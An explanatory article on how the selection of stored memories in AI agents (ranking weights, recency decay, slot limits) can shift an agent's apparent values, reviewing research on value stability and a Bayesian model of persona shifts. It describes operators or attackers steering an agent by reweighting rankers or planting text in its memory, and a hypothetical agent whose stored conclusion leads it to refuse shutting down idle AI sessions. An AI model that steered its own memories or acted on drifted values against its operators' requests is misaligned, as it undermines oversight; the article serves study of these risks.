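# How the selection of stored memories can steer an AI agent's values

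## How an agent's memories reach the model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to continue text, carries out a task one action at a time. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a search engine or an ordering system, reads the result and chooses the next action. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn its input into output, and in ordinary use they don't change between sessions. An agent seems to remember last month's work because software stores notes outside the model and later puts some of them into the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output.

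An agent in long use collects far more notes than it needs for any one decision, so only some are selected for the model to read. Some notes record plain facts, while others describe how an earlier job went, what it required and who was pleased. The same model may act on different priorities depending on which of these accounts it reads. Retrieval selection, the choice of which stored notes enter the context, is therefore a possible way to influence the goals and values an agent appears to have.

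Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the arrangement into two short equations. Slightly simplified, they are:

m = R(M, o, Q)

a = π(o, m, Q)

M is the memory store, everything the agent keeps outside the model's weights. o is the agent's current observation, and Q is its task. The retrieval step R takes all three and returns m, the small part of the store that the model receives, and the model π then produces the action a. M does not appear in the second equation, so the store affects the action only through m. In *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, Gou (2026) makes the same point about language models generally, that outside information affects the output only once a system has retrieved and inserted it. A record can stay intact on disk for years without having any effect because others always rank above it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for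 AI Agents* (2026) calls this "functional forgetting".

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using documents retrieved from an external collection, shares many mechanisms with agent memory. Hu and colleagues distinguish the two on the grounds that RAG draws on a largely static body of knowledge, while an agent's memory grows and changes through the agent's own interactions.

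### From a saved note to a line in the prompt

The first step is to write records, which are single stored items such as a fact, a preference, a past episode or a lesson drawn from it. CrewAI's *Memory*, a manual for developers of agents, describes software in which a language model breaks the output of each finished task into separate statements and scores each one for importance. A record is therefore often an interpretation of events, and the kind of interpretation can affect what the agent does. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village whose inhabitants were language-model agents. A user asked one of them, a student called Klaus, to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. With only raw observations to draw on, Klaus chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often. When the store also held "reflections", general statements that the model had inferred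 from the observations, including that Klaus was passionate about research, he chose Maria, who shared that interest.

Next the software turns the record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that, read as arrows in a space of many dimensions, point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v:

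cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction. The similarity is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8.

When a request arrives, the same embedding model converts it to an arrow too, and the retriever, the component that finds candidate records, looks for stored arrows close to it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, found that this vector search is the dominant design for memory kept outside the model. They report that a system typically filters first on labels such as date, task or type of memory, then runs an approximate search for the nearest neighbours, because comparing the request exactly with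 every record is slow in a large store. Many systems add keyword search, often using a formula called BM25 that scores overlap in wording. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, tested memory systems on questions about 252 research papers and found that adding BM25 to embedding search changed the scores more than anything else they tried.

The ranker, a rule or a trained model, then orders the candidates, and the system keeps the first k (the "top k") or as many as fit within a text limit. This cutoff can decide which system wins a comparison. In a test by Sheverev and colleagues on a second set of 81 papers, a system called Graphiti won clearly when it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question, but ranked last when it was limited to about 30,000.

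Finally, the software pastes the remaining records into the prompt as ordinary text. CrewAI's framework does this before each task. Some other agents retrieve records once at the start, and others do so at every step.

Context windows, the limits on how much text a model can take in, now reach a million tokens (word fragments) or more. Sheverev and colleagues argue that selecting memories is still useful because long contexts are slow and costly, and models tend to lose what is in the middle of them. Using everything can also make an agent's answers vaguer. *Generative Agents* gives an example from its simulated village, where an agent named Isabella was asked what she was passionate about. The model spoke vaguely of collaborations and cleanliness in a café when it was given a summary of all her experiences, but talked about making people feel welcome and planning events when it was given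 the relevant memories. Her history was the same both times, so the passion she expressed depended on how much of that history reached the model and in what form.

### The usual ranking signals

The village simulation is also where the standard ranking rule comes from. It scores every record on three signals and adds them up:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each hour of village time since the agent last retrieved the record, which leaves about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Retrieving a record therefore gives it an advantage in the next selection. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it writes the record, in response to a prompt about how "poignant" the event is. The model gave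 tidying a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. The software rescales all three signals to between 0 and 1, and in the published system every α is 1.

Those equal weights were chosen for convenience, but Sheverev and colleagues judge that most retrieval-based memories still use the same scoring scheme. *MEMOIR* (2026) likewise describes the retrieval layer under agent memory as often a fixed scoring function. The weights vary. *AURA* (2026) sets recency at 0.3, importance at 0.4 and relevance at 0.3. *AgentIR* (2026) keeps the bonus for recency so small that it only breaks ties between records that match the request about equally well. CrewAI's framework lets the developer choose the weights, and the examples in its manual set recency at 0.5 for a fast-moving project and 0.1 for a long-lived knowledge base. Some newer rankers learn their weights from the results of past tasks,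 so no person sets them directly.

A retrieval rule's stated weights can mislead an auditor about what the system shows its model. The rule in *MEMTIER* (2026) gives keyword match a weight of 0.35 and the decay of old records 0.25. But the BM25 score used for keyword match has no upper limit, while the other signals do, so in practice keyword match dominates the sum. A raw BM25 score above 2.0 also switches off the penalty for age.

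### A purchasing agent with one free slot

An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. A company runs an agent that buys parts. A request has come in, the context has room for one more record, and two candidates are left. Record A tells how checking a supplier's safety certificate caused a delay but avoided a recall. Record B tells how taking the cheapest quote earned praise. Record A is closer to the request, with a relevance of 0.80 against 0.70. Record B is much fresher, with a recency of 0.90 against 0.20. Leave importance aside, give recency the weight w and relevance the weight 1 − w, and the scores are

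A: 0.80(1 − w) + 0.20w = 0.80 − 0.60w

B: 0.70(1 − w) + 0.90w = 0.70 + 0.20w

The two memories' scores are equal when 0.10 = 0.80w, which gives w = 0.125. The model receives the memory of a check that avoided a recall when w is below 0.125, and the memory of praise for a low price when w is above it.

| Recency weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Record shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.71 | A |
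| 0.125 | 0.725 | 0.725 | tie |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |

The switch comes early because A's lead in relevance is only 0.10, while its deficit in recency is 0.70. With equal weights, the default in 2023, record B outscores A by a wide margin, so the model receives B. The older lesson drops out because of its age, even if nobody dislikes safety checks.

The half-life setting can also flip the result. CrewAI's framework computes recency from a half-life, the number of days it takes the signal to drop by half. The manual's example for a fast-moving project uses a half-life of seven days, so A's recency of 0.20 means it is about 16 days old, and B's 0.90 means it is about a day old. That example also gives relevance a weight of 0.3, and if the two records are equally important, B beats A by 0.32. The manual's example for a knowledge base uses a half-life of 180 days and a relevance weight of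 0.5. With those settings, A's recency rises to 0.94, and A wins by about 0.04. Which example a developer copied would therefore determine which record the agent retrieved from the same store.

When each signal is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the village simulation, adding or deleting a third record can change which of A and B ranks higher, even if A and B stay the same. This is because rescaling sets the lowest value present to 0 and the highest to 1. If A and B were the only records, A would score 1 on relevance and 0 on recency, B would score the reverse, and the switch would move from 0.125 to 0.5.

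### Memory without a ranker

Some agents load memory files at the start of a session instead of searching for the notes that best fit the task. Claude Code, a programming agent, has two kinds of memory file. According to Anthropic, its maker, the user writes one kind, which holds instructions, and the model writes the other, which holds lessons from earlier work. Both load at the start of every session, but the model's own notes load only up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. A lesson on line 230 therefore doesn't load at the start, however well it fits the task. In effect, the model selects which lessons will load when it decides their order in the file. Anthropic also says that the model treats both kinds of file as context and that nothing enforces them.

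ChatGPT also now does part of its selection when it writes memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its memory feature began in April 2024 with "saved memories", a list of separate notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A background process was added in April 2025, and a more capable version began to replace it in June 2026. This process reads across many past conversations and synthesises a single memory state, which it keeps revising. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went. Such synthesis omits some details and rewords the rest. In the purchasing case, a summariser might reduce both records to "the team values quick, cheap orders", and no later change of weights would recover the certificate unless the original record survived somewhere.

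Most systems select memories both when storing them and when retrieving them. CrewAI's framework ranks records at retrieval, but it also compares each new record with existing ones, and when the similarity exceeds 0.85, a language model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete the old one. If a ranker chooses among intact records, an investigator can change which records are shown and keep everything else the same. Once a summary has replaced the originals, it is hard to separate what was stored from what was selected.

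### Who can affect the choice

The user has the most visible controls. A buyer who mentions certificates in the request makes record A more relevant without changing any setting. ChatGPT's users can also delete or correct what it remembers, or select "Don't mention this again". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that this option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete its source. However, the list of sources that may appear under a reply doesn't necessarily show everything that influenced the reply.

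The operator, the company that builds or runs the agent, sets the weights, the half-life, the size of the cut and which parts of the store can be searched. It can also restrict a search to records from named sources, if the software tagged records with their source when it wrote them. An operator that preferred cheap orders to checked ones could get record B to the model by raising w, without putting a false record in the store or an instruction in the prompt.

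Outsiders can contribute to an agent's memories by writing text that the agent stores or searches. OpenAI lists connected applications such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT's memory can draw on, and anyone can email a Gmail user. A supplier's message to the purchasing agent may become one of its records. Such messages are usually innocent, but an attacker can plant text to get it into the agent's memory.

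Whoever trains the ranker decides what it scores highly, and whoever trains the embedding model decides what counts as similar before any weights are applied. Both are often trained by companies other than the agent's developer. CrewAI's manual lists embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and several other suppliers, and switching between them can change which memories are considered for retrieval.

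The model itself can also influence which memories are selected. Sheverev and colleagues credit MemGPT, a 2023 system, with the principle that an agent manages its own memory. The model calls tools to add notes and search an archive, so it words the queries and decides when to search. Even when selection follows a fixed formula, a model commonly assigns the importance scores. With the *AURA* weights, record A trails record B by 0.18 on recency and relevance combined, and an importance rating five points higher on the ten-point scale would be enough to put A ahead.

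## What it means for an agent's values to depend on its context

Suppose the purchasing agent reads record B, about the praise for a cheap order, and then buys from the lowest bidder without checking the safety certificate. It would have checked if it had read record A instead. Someone who saw only the purchases would conclude that the agent cared more about price in the first case. Yet nobody retrained the model, and both records were in the memory store both times. Whether the agent's values changed depends on what "values" means.

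### Apparent values and how to test them

Nobody can yet read a model's values directly from its weights, so researchers infer them from choices. Take the store M and the retrieval step R as before, and let q stand for the task and the current observation together. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action a:

π(a | q, R(q, M))

An agent's apparent values are the goals and priorities that best explain its choices in a given context. The weights fix the function π, but the retrieved records R(q, M) are one of its inputs. Retrieving different records can therefore change the agent's choices, and so change the values an observer would infer from them.

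There are several ways to find what "best explains" a set of choices. A common one is the Thurstonian model, which treats the agent's liking for each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The agent picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw, so the probability that it picks X over Y is

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.84. A program searches for the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most likely, and the resulting μ is the outcome's utility. Suppose the purchasing agent picks a checked supplier over the cheapest one 84% of the time after reading record A and 31% of the time after reading record B. If the square root equals 1, the checked supplier's utility is about 1.0 higher than the cheapest supplier's after record A and about 0.5 lower after record B.

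A ranking intervention tests whether the selection of records caused such a difference. The experimenter keeps the model, the store and the request the same, and changes only which records the model sees. For two selection rules R₁ and R₂, the effect on an action is

Δ(a) = π(a | q, R₁(q, M)) − π(a | q, R₂(q, M))

In the example, Δ for choosing the checked supplier is 0.84 − 0.31 = 0.53. A fair test needs many runs, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. The two sets should also have similar numbers of records and similar lengths, or the experimenter may measure the effect of a longer prompt. An agent that saves a note after every job changes its own store, so the experimenter has to restore M from a copy before each run. Adding a record to the store or rewording the request would be a different experiment.

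### Four changes that look alike

A large Δ shows that selection changed what the agent did, but not how. The agent could make the same purchase because the record changed its beliefs, contained an order it followed, shifted its priorities or led it to play a different character.

| What changes | A record that could cause it | A way to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "One in fifty unchecked parts failed last year" | State the failure rate in the request and see whether the effect disappears |
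| Instruction followed | "Always take the cheapest quote" | Attribute the record to someone with no authority, or have the user ask for the opposite |
| Priority | An account of a job in which everyone put speed ahead of safety | State the facts, remove any orders, and look for the same trade-off in other tasks |
| Persona | Old transcripts in which the agent talked like a ruthless dealmaker | Look for changes in tone, self-description and unrelated choices |

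Beliefs and priorities are hard to separate because choices depend on both. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that an unchecked part is unsafe, L the weight it gives to a recall, and c the weight it gives to a delay. The agent checks the certificate when pL is greater than c. If c = 3, L = 200 and p = 1%, then pL is 2 and the agent skips the check. A record about a narrowly avoided recall might raise p to 2%, making pL 4, so the agent checks. But it would also check if p stayed at 1% and L rose to 400. To find out which changed, an experimenter can add test results to the request showing that 1% of these parts fail. An agent whose belief had changed should go back to skipping the check, while one whose priority had changed should still make it. This test works only if the agent accepts the stated figure.

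Asking the agent what it believes is less reliable, because context can change a model's answer without removing what it knows. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a sentence before each question suggested that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance level. The researchers traced the effect to a single feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, linked to refusing requests. Suppressing that feature brought accuracy back to 93%, which suggests that the model could still work out most of the answers it had gotten wrong.

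An instruction can greatly change what an agent buys while barely changing its priorities. An agent that has read "always take the cheapest quote" may still put safety above price in every decision the instruction doesn't cover. If the agent buys an unsafe part, the company is harmed either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. The company can teach the agent to ignore instructions found in old notes, but this won't correct a changed priority, because there is no instruction to ignore.

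Companies train language models to play a character, or persona, usually a helpful assistant. In the podcast *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Brink Lindsey and his son Jack, who leads a research group at Anthropic, discuss how models can slip out of this character and into others. A change of persona should affect many behaviors at once. If the purchasing agent had slipped into the persona of a dealmaker, it might also bluff in negotiations and write curt emails, which giving more weight to price would not explain.

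### Herd's argument about agents that remember

Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent can effectively change its goals by storing new conclusions. An LLM is a large language model, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Herd uses "alignment" to mean how well an agent's goals and conduct fit what people want of it.

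Herd first argues that agents are more useful if they can learn on the job, which gives developers a strong reason to build ones that do. A person who could form no new memories would be hard to employ, even for data entry, because most jobs involve small lessons about common errors and odd cases. Similarly, an agent that has worked out how to do something shouldn't have to work it out again, since it might fail the second time. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, and thought that agents were still too incompetent to do so. Claude Code and ChatGPT both write their own memories now, so this part of his forecast has held up well.

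Herd then argues that the conclusions worth storing are those that change what the agent does. He grants that most of these, such as which folder a report belongs in, only help the agent pursue its existing goals, but a few will change how those goals apply. His main example is an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on a problem, it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and it stores that conclusion. Its training and stated values haven't changed, but it now applies those values to these animals or AIs as well.

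This example may show only a change of belief. A child who becomes a vegetarian on learning that meat comes from killed animals, another of Herd's examples, may have cared about animals all along. Herd's wording allows for this, since he writes of "functional" alignment, meaning alignment in conduct, and says that he uses "goals" and "values" interchangeably. The test from the purchasing case can be applied here too. A user could ask the agent to shut down some idle AI sessions and add that, for this task, "people" means only human beings. If the agent complies, the stored conclusion had changed how it interpreted a word. If it still gives weight to the sessions' interests, something closer to a priority has changed. The distinction is less clear than it was for faulty parts, because deciding who counts as a person, unlike measuring a part's failure rate, is already partly a moral judgement.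 A record that changes whom the agent counts as a person may therefore also change its priorities.

The same example can take the other two forms. The sentence "Treat AI agents as people", saved from an old email, would be an instruction. A memory store full of conversations in which the agent spoke as a campaigner for AI rights might lead it to adopt that persona.

Herd's argument also depends on it being hard to block the dangerous lessons while keeping the useful ones. He thinks it is hard because the same learning process produces both, but he doesn't claim to prove that filtering must fail, and he proposes remedies that include reviewing what an agent is about to conclude. If these steps are right, an agent that behaved well when its developer tested it could behave differently after months of use. Herd also describes a more speculative possibility, "value crystallization", in which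 an agent that reflects on its own beliefs and values gradually makes them consistent and then stops changing. He thinks the result could be good or bad, and might depend heavily on the order in which the agent learned things.

He admits that his evidence was thin. It consisted of reports that ChatGPT sometimes claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and that models made radical statements when left to talk to each other at length. He hadn't examined either set of reports closely. He called for experiments in simple text-based worlds, and researchers have since run experiments with stored memories.

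Most readers who replied to the essay agreed with it, and two of the replies bear on retrieval. One reader, summarising an argument by the essayist Gwern, wrote that in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by text in the context, is "way too weak to matter" for acquiring new skills. If it were equally weak for values, stored notes could do little harm unless developers also used them to retrain the weights. But values may differ from skills, because a model that can't learn a new trade from a page of notes can still read there that it should count AIs as people.

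Another reader observed that ChatGPT either knows a fact from an earlier session or doesn't, and that it seems to draw on only a few sessions at a time, as one would expect from retrieval. The conclusion about "people" affects the agent only when the ranker selects it. If a user asks the agent to shut down idle sessions and that record is retrieved, the agent might refuse. If a newer record about saving computing costs is retrieved instead, the same agent shuts them down. Its apparent values could therefore switch back and forth between requests, rather than drift gradually, even though the store hasn't changed.

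### Do models have stable values?

In one sense, a model's values never depend on its context, because its weights determine what it would do after reading any possible set of records. The policy π describes all of this behavior. Researchers disagree about whether something much simpler, a single ranking of outcomes with fixed trade-offs, can predict the model's choices in every context.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger models come close to having a single set of values that holds across contexts. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from about 500 described outcomes, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers. The utilities were internally consistent, more so in larger models, and different companies' models converged on similar ones. They also held up when the questions were translated into seven languages or reworded,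 and when unrelated text was placed before them. The paper treats the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. On this view, the model has values of its own, and its answers in any one context reflect them imperfectly. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes this work and then disputes it.

Trhlik and colleagues treat values as belonging to a model and its context together. They note that earlier checks varied only the form of the question, although in real use a model is usually in the middle of a task. They therefore asked the same questions under five framings. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. The fifth, the neutral framing, gave only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. Five models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet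 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had each model compare 15 countries, two at a time, on six traits. The questions followed an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had put 20.3 million comparisons of places to GPT-4o-mini and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North. Four of the traits were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, were more factual. For 76.7% of country-trait pairs (such as Kenya on vibes), the country's rank differed significantly between at least two framings. The share was 89.3% for matters of taste and 51.3% for the more factual traits.

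The 76.7% is a generous count, because five framings form ten pairs and a difference in any one pair is enough. A stricter test compared two framings at a time, for one model and one trait, and found significant differences in 37% of 300 comparisons. Changing the form of the question had much less effect. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the framing made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 3 of 30. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made a significant difference in 8 of 150, about the 5% expected by chance.

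All five models also shifted in the same direction in each context, towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when given only the bare question. Most audits use bare questions, so they sample one end of the range, which auditors may mistake for the middle.

The other experiment directly challenged Mazeika and colleagues. It used 50 outcomes in six domains, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, rescued animals, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. The broad ordering held across framings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means two orderings are identical. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two framings. The ordering changed most among animals, human lives and outcomes that concerned the model itself. It changed least among world events, where outcomes such as nuclear war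 are easy to rank.

Trade-offs changed more across framings than rankings did. An exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, for example how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five framings was 2.47 times the smallest. The typical difference between two framings was a factor of 1.55. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions under the video framing and for none under the other three framings.

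Choices between pairs reveal only differences in utility, so the researchers had to pick a zero point to calculate these ratios. They used "no change" in every framing. A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If the denominator falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the exchange rate doubles even though the utility has barely changed. This probably explains some of the more extreme results, such as the averages of 38-fold at the 95th percentile, but it affects the median less. Random variation in the votes would also push any largest-to-smallest ratio above 1.

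The effects looked smaller in free writing than in forced choices, such as those a purchasing agent constantly makes. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write freely on 100 topics under the five framings and scored the texts for emotion and personality. They found real but slight differences, with a median of 0.3 percentage points.

Trhlik and colleagues varied the task and gave the models no stored memories, so their figures don't measure how far a ranker could shift an agent's values. They also say they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. A model writing for Reddit may pick what it thinks a Reddit user would pick, which is closer to adopting a persona or following an unstated instruction than to changing its priorities. The study does show that apparent values can shift considerably while the weights and the question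 stay the same. Retrieved memories are also part of the context and could have the same effect, and they often bear more directly on the choice than the name of a website does.

### A stable core with variable expression

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, try to accommodate both findings. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same scale as those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The scale has ten values, taken from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, security and benevolence. Answers varied even when the question stayed the same, which the researchers call "swing", but they tended to vary around a centre that was hard to move, which they call "rigidity". Their summary is a short equation:

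v = C(P, E)

Here v stands for the values the model expresses, P for its weights, E for the prompt and its surroundings, and C for the written reasoning that turns P and E into an answer. An agent's retrieved memories would be part of E.

To measure the effect of E, the researchers described situations with varying pressure from money, social norms, hierarchy or risk to the community. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily, while benevolence and universalism, a concern for the welfare of everyone, hardly changed. If memories work like these prompts, a ranker could more easily make an agent look ambitious than unkind. Reasoning before answering made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to pressure from money, norms and hierarchy, but 13% more responsive to risk. A record about an avoided recall might therefore have more effect on a purchasing agent that reasons before it orders.

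The evidence for a fixed core is weaker than the evidence for variation around it. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure", so a preference that changed with every context wouldn't count as a value. They note that the answers of 11 of 21 representative models varied less than those of any national group. But one person who took the survey many times would presumably also vary less than a nation, so this isn't strong evidence of an unusually firm core. Part of their case for rigidity rests on a task in which models predicted the emoji in a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer, which may reflect a lack of skill rather than values.

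It is also uncertain which values change under pressure and which stay stable. In a separate test on two small models, the researchers looked for the least intensive method that would move each value towards a target. They classed benevolence as movable by a prompt and power as needing retraining, roughly the reverse of the pattern under pressure. Both results could be right, since a value that changes easily may be hard to move in a chosen direction. But an operator couldn't use either one to predict what a given set of memories would do. The pressure prompts also included persona descriptions, so some of the movement may have come from the models playing a part.

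All three groups could be right about what they measured. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent, while Trhlik and colleagues found that the smallest of their five models was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. A model can become more consistent within each context yet differ more between contexts, because it picks up more of what each context implies. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a spread of 0.453 and those from Claude Opus 4.6 a spread of 0.480, while the ten other closed models they compared ranged from 0.065 to 0.221. However, the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested differ in size, maker and training, and are too few to establish a trend.

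### Whether trained character carries over

Companies train models to have a certain character, which ideally would stay the same whatever the agent reads. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model, Claude, often change Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also writes that the company's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on identifying which contextual factors drove the model's decisions. In an agent with a memory, the retrieved records are among those factors, so an investigator would need to know which records the model was given.

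Some training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (listed under May 2026 on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training involved giving advice and the test involved acting. Training on cases that resembled the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. How widely a model applies a value may therefore depend on how it learned that value, and a company can't assume that a model that behaves well in a familiar test will also behave well with an unfamiliar set of memories.

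An auditor cannot test every set of memories, because an agent with 1,000 records and room for five has about 8.25 trillion possible selections. Any one ranker will produce only a tiny fraction of these, so the auditor could sample the sets that the agent's usual requests retrieve. Those samples would go out of date whenever someone changed the ranker's weights. If Mazeika and colleagues are right, this should matter little for the large choices, since a few contexts would reveal most of what there is to know about them. But if values belong to a model and a context together, the audit no longer covers the agent once an operator changes the recency weight from 0.05 to 0.50.

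## How many retrieved records it takes to change behaviour

A ranker can usually show the model only a few records. If five accounts of praised shortcuts barely affected the purchasing agent but fifty made it careless, the slot limit k would matter more than most other settings. A short equation predicts how many examples it takes to shift a language model into a different persona. The tests of this equation used lists of questions and answers, not agents' memories, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but the equation does show which quantities matter.

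### Context as evidence about the writer

The equation treats in-context learning as a kind of inference. In training, a language model learned to continue text by many writers, some careful and some reckless. It predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of writer produced the text so far. After a transcript in which an assistant repeatedly puts price ahead of safety, the most likely continuation is that it does so again, and in an agent that continuation is the next action.

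Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, expresses the idea in two lines. Let x be the context, y the next output and c a "concept", meaning a persona or a task:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x)

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

In the first line, the output is a blend of what each persona would produce, weighted by how probable the persona is given the context. In the second, each weight is proportional to the persona's prior probability, p(c), multiplied by the probability that the persona would produce the text in the context. Researchers call this weight the model's "belief" in a persona, which is different from a belief about how often unchecked parts fail. They need only assume that the model's output changes as if it carried out this calculation.

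### From prior odds to a crossover point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, simplify the problem to two options: a target persona c and its complement c′, which covers all other behaviour. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other gives the odds, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

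log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, b, which is negative when the model rarely shows the persona unprompted. The second term is the evidence in the context. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each example that doesn't fit a persona counts equally against it, a rule they took from research on how people learn concepts. If all N examples fit the target persona, none count against it and all N count against its complement, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N.

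In practice the evidence grows more slowly, because each repeated example adds less than the one before. Earlier studies found that the part of a model's prediction error that examples can remove shrinks as a power of the number of examples, to about A/n^α at the nth example. Adding up N such terms gives approximately A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues write this total as γN^(1−α), where γ measures the strength of the examples and α measures how much repetition weakens their effect. With α = 0, every example counts in full, while with α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

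The last term covers activation steering, in which researchers change the model's internal activity directly. They record the activity that two contrasting sets of text produce, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference back with strength m while the model runs. If the network represents the persona as a direction in its activity, this shifts the log odds by a fixed amount a for each unit of m, whatever the text says. The complete equation is

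log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The ordinary sigmoid function converts log odds into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

One intermediate equation in the paper reverses the signs, which would make extra examples weaken the persona. The final equation, given here, agrees with the experiments. The two options are equally likely when the log odds are zero, and solving for N gives the crossover point:

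N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

### A worked case with sixteen records

Retrieval doesn't directly alter a model's internal activity, so m is 0 for an ordinary memory system. As an example with invented values, suppose the purchasing agent has a prior of b = −6 for a "price first" persona, or odds of about 1 to 400, and that γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. The crossover is then at (6/1.5)² = 16 records.

| Consistent records shown (N) | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
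|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.00 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.50 | −4.50 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 3.35 | −2.65 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 4.74 | −1.26 | 22% |
| 16 | 6.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 6.71 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 40 | 9.49 | 3.49 | 97% |

The first record adds 1.5 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds only 0.19, yet the first raises the probability by less than one percentage point and the sixteenth by almost five. A sigmoid is flat where one option is nearly certain and steepest in the middle, so records that each add less evidence than the last can still produce a threshold in behaviour. A tester who showed the agent one to three of these records and saw almost no change might conclude that they were harmless. The threshold is spread over many records, and in this case it takes ten more to go from 22% to 67%.

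The crossover is very sensitive to the prior. If b were −3 instead of −6, or if internal steering added 3 to the log odds, the crossover would be at four records. If training had lowered b to −12, it would be at 64.

### What the slot limit does

Under this equation, the probability of the persona would stay at 6.6% for an agent with five slots, even if its store held thousands of stories about praised shortcuts. If an operator raised k from 10 to 20 to make the agent better informed, and the ranker filled the extra slots with more of these stories, that probability could triple.

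Keeping k small doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour will stay the same. Five records would reach the crossover if the prior probability were about 3.4% rather than 0.2%, or if each record had a stronger effect (γ of about 2.7). Small probabilities also add up over many decisions, so an agent with a 6.6% chance of putting price first on each order would do so about seven times in a hundred orders.

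Real searches usually return records that point in different directions. Bigelow and colleagues tested only uniform sets, but their rule for counting mismatches suggests an extension. If N₊ of the N records support the persona and N₋ oppose it, then

log odds = b + γN^(−α)(N₊ − N₋)

With the same invented values and 20 slots, this extension gives the following:

| Supporting records | Opposing records | Probability of the persona |
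|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 67% |
| 19 | 1 | 51% |
| 18 | 2 | 35% |
| 15 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2% |

If the extension is right, a few counterexamples have a large effect, and leaving them out can change behaviour as much as adding new material. A ranker that replaced five opposing records with five more supporting ones would raise the probability from 6.6% to 67%, even if every record were true.

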